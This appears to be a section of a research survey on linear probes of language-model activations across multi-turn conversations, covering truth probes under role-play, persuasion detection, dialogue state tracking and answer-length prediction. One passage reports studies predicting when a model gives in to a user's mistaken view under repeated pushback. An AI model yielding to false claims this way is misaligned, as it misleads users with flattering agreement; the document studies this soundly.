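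The reversal seems to depend on the role the model is playing. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Stories presented as fiction changed it much less. Adding one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras moved the margin much of the way back. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversal as role-playing rather than a change in what the model knows.

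This makes it harder to tell whether the model has lost information or the probe no longer fits. After the chakra conversation, the probe was wrong about what was true, but it matched the answers Gemma now gave. It no longer measured truth, but it still tracked something relevant to the output. A user probe could fail in a similar way if the model began to write as a character the user had invented.

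Testing the probe late in a conversation might miss the problem, because the probe still worked on general questions. The test has to include questions about the conversation's topic. Steering needs the same check. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that pushed answers towards "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. It pushed them towards "no" after the chakra conversation, but after the consciousness conversation its effect was much the same as with no earlier conversation.

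### Retraining the probe on later turns

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) compares probes on conversations in which the user reveals a task over several turns. The probes have to detect when the model has enough information to answer. A probe trained on single-turn requests signalled this too early in 74% to 98% of conversations, by an average of 1.3 to 2.3 turns. Probes trained on states from the multi-turn conversations achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.925 to 0.935.

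The information was therefore available in the states, and the first probe was a poor fit. But a classifier that used only the words of the user's messages scored 0.91. Among conversations at the same turn, it scored 0.79, about the same as the probes. The fraction of the conversation completed was almost as good a predictor as the probe.

Retraining can therefore show that a property is still recoverable, but it also lets the new probe learn shortcuts from later turns. Such shortcuts would be especially easy to learn from the conversations of Neplenbroek and colleagues. A new probe trained on states from the sixth round would probably score well, but so would a text search for "I'm a woman".

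### Where persuasion becomes visible

A probe can also lose accuracy because the conversation has moved on. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B to detect whether one speaker had persuaded the other. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, roughly 100 per class. Llama only processed the transcripts and took no part in the training or test conversations.

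Researchers tested the probe after every turn on two collections of conversations. In PersuasionForGood, one person tries to get another to donate to charity, usually over about 20 turns. In DailyPersuasion, language models play both speakers for about 10 turns. In the human conversations, the probe did best at turns 8, 10 and 12, when people tended to say whether they would donate. In the model-written conversations, it was weak for most of the conversation, then separated the outcomes perfectly at the second-to-last turn.

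The peaks follow the structure of the datasets. People agreed or refused around the middle of the conversation, then discussed details and said goodbye, while the artificial speakers resisted until the last turn or two. Prompting Llama directly gave peaks at roughly the same turns, so the pattern probably comes from the text and depends little on the probe.

The later decline is more relevant to conversation history. By turn 18, the transcript still contained the agreement or refusal from turn 10, but the probe predicted the outcome less well. In one failed attempt at persuasion, its estimate fell sharply when the person refused and rose again at "Have a nice day!". Jaipersaud and colleagues concluded that the probe confused a friendly ending with persuasion. Using only the state at the end of the transcript gave too much weight to the most recent mood.

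PersuasionForGood contains few refusals, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write more unsuccessful examples. GPT-4.1's style could have helped the probe identify these examples. Comparing the probe with a word classifier trained on the same 100 conversations per class would show how much the probe adds, especially since the word classifier would also have to generalise from artificial to human conversations.

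### One token, an average or a learned summary

In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) compared several ways of combining states over time. They wanted to predict, from the first 5% to 10% of a reply, whether the model would give in to a user's mistaken or contested view. Their roughly 14,000 examples come from conversations in which the user keeps pressing the model. In one setting, the user starts with a false claim and pushes back four times, more strongly each time.

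The simpler probes used either the state at the current token or a running average of states. A stronger one used a small Transformer layer that learned how to combine the whole sequence. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's own method first trains an encoder f to compress all the states so far, xₜ, into 128 numbers. A second network, T, has to predict the next summary from the current one. Training reduces the error

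L = ‖T(f(xₜ)) − f̄(xₜ₊₁)‖₁

where f̄ is a slowly updated copy of f and the bars mean adding up the absolute differences. In a version with labels, the encoder also learns to predict whether the model will give in.

On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the encoder trained with labels gave the best predictions in both settings, ahead of the Transformer layer. The encoder trained without labels did better than chance. The labelled encoder is far more flexible than a logistic regression, so some of its advantage may come from learning the task. The Transformer layer is a fairer comparison because it also learns from labels and uses the whole sequence.

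A test on the much smaller Pythia-160M illustrates the problem with single tokens. In a text that moved from a football match to a rainstorm to a library, the states at the word "and" resembled each other more than the states around them. The learned summaries grouped each "and" with its scene. Averaging four neighbouring states gave a smooth sequence but blurred the changes of scene.

A running average over a whole conversation has the opposite weakness because it dilutes information, as pooling encoder states does. It may suit a property that shows throughout, such as hostility, but not a detail the user mentions once. A baseline that uses only the number of times the user has pushed back would also be useful, since models may give in more often under stronger pressure.

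### Slots stay readable near the decision, values near their mention

Dokme and Heck's work is the closest current counterpart to the AllSlots task. They computed the slot scores given earlier from the model's activations just before it acts, not from its generated text.

The results for values differed from those for slots. Dokme and Heck tested 3,255 cases in which the user had stated a value exactly three turns earlier. A probe identified the value with 96% to 99% accuracy from the states averaged over the value's words, but with only 18% to 31% accuracy from the state at the position just before the action.

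The high score at the mention is not very informative, because the words of the value appear at that point in the text. It matters more whether the value is available when the model has to use it. When the researchers added the name of the slot after the decision point, the same probe identified the value with 62% to 94% accuracy. The value had been accessible through attention at the decision point, but the model had not yet copied it there.

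The unfinished sentence about the user's age or gender may also prompt the model to retrieve an attribute that an ordinary position might not contain. If so, the scores Neplenbroek and colleagues report partly measure what the model retrieves when prompted.

To test whether the models use the earlier mention, Dokme and Heck prevented later positions from attending to it. Accuracy on the value fell from 47–61% to 20–24%, while blocking attention to other stretches of the same length had almost no effect. The early dialogue probing studies lacked this kind of causal intervention.

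Old values also kept some influence after users replaced them. The researchers compared pairs of conversations with the same value in the same place, where only the closing message determined whether it still applied. Blocking the mention of the value lowered its log probability relative to its competitor by an average of 14.66 when it was current and 6.31 when the user had replaced it. When models used outdated values in their searches, blocking the outdated mention corrected 17 of 28 errors in a Qwen model and 47 of 121 in a Llama model. In many of these cases, the current value was still accessible, but the old one interfered.

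Dokme and Heck built a practical system that uses both activations and text. A linear probe on the activations decides which slots to add or remove from the model's database query, and fixed rules take the values from the user's messages. Across five models, the share of exactly correct queries rose from 31.8% to 62.1%, and the share of completed tasks from 27.2% to 37.1%.

A separate tracker, a small language model trained on the text, reached 54.9% and 37.2%. The activations therefore helped produce more accurate queries than the text did, but not more completed tasks. The fixed rules also contributed to the result, so this isn't a clean comparison of activations and text.

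### Length, in the tokens still to come

UtteranceLoc is the task of predicting how far along a conversation is. No one appears to have published a direct successor that probes a chat model for the number of turns already passed. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest work, and it probes for the number of tokens remaining in a model's current answer. The two tasks may overlap, because the labels for UtteranceLoc may also depend on how much of the conversation is still to come.

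Merzouk and colleagues trained linear probes on three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to predict how many tokens of the answer remained. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, always guessing the median gave an average error of 70.2 tokens. Estimating the length once at the end of the prompt and counting down reduced the error to 44.0, and a probe that read the state at every token reduced it to 36.6. The states during the answer therefore contained information about length beyond the initial estimate.

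The words of the prompt explain part of the initial estimate. Always guessing the median length gave an error of 58.7 tokens, a simple model using prompt length and word frequencies 50.5, and the probe 42.3. Repeated answers to the same prompt also varied in length, with an average spread of 34.8, which limits what any method could predict from the prompt. Taking the text model as the floor and that spread as the ceiling, a new calculation with Garg's formula gives

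U = (50.5 − 42.3) / (50.5 − 34.8) ≈ 0.52

The probe recovered about half of what the simple text model had missed. This fraction is approximate because the figures come from slightly different measurements.

In Qwen3-4B, the estimate jumped by an average of 72.8 tokens at the word "Wait", where the model often goes back over its reasoning. The estimate hardly changed at comparable positions elsewhere. The probe may have detected that more work was coming, or it may have learned to give that word a high score, as Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge.

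The probes' performance also depended on their training data. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat the median guess on 29 of 44 tests with other datasets, while those trained on artificial counting tasks did so on only 2 of 28.

A program could count elapsed turns perfectly from the markers that separate messages in the model's input, so a probe's high score on this task would be little evidence of what the model had inferred about the conversation. Such a probe would be more useful as a control, to check whether a probe for agreement or a goodbye could be relying on the turn number.
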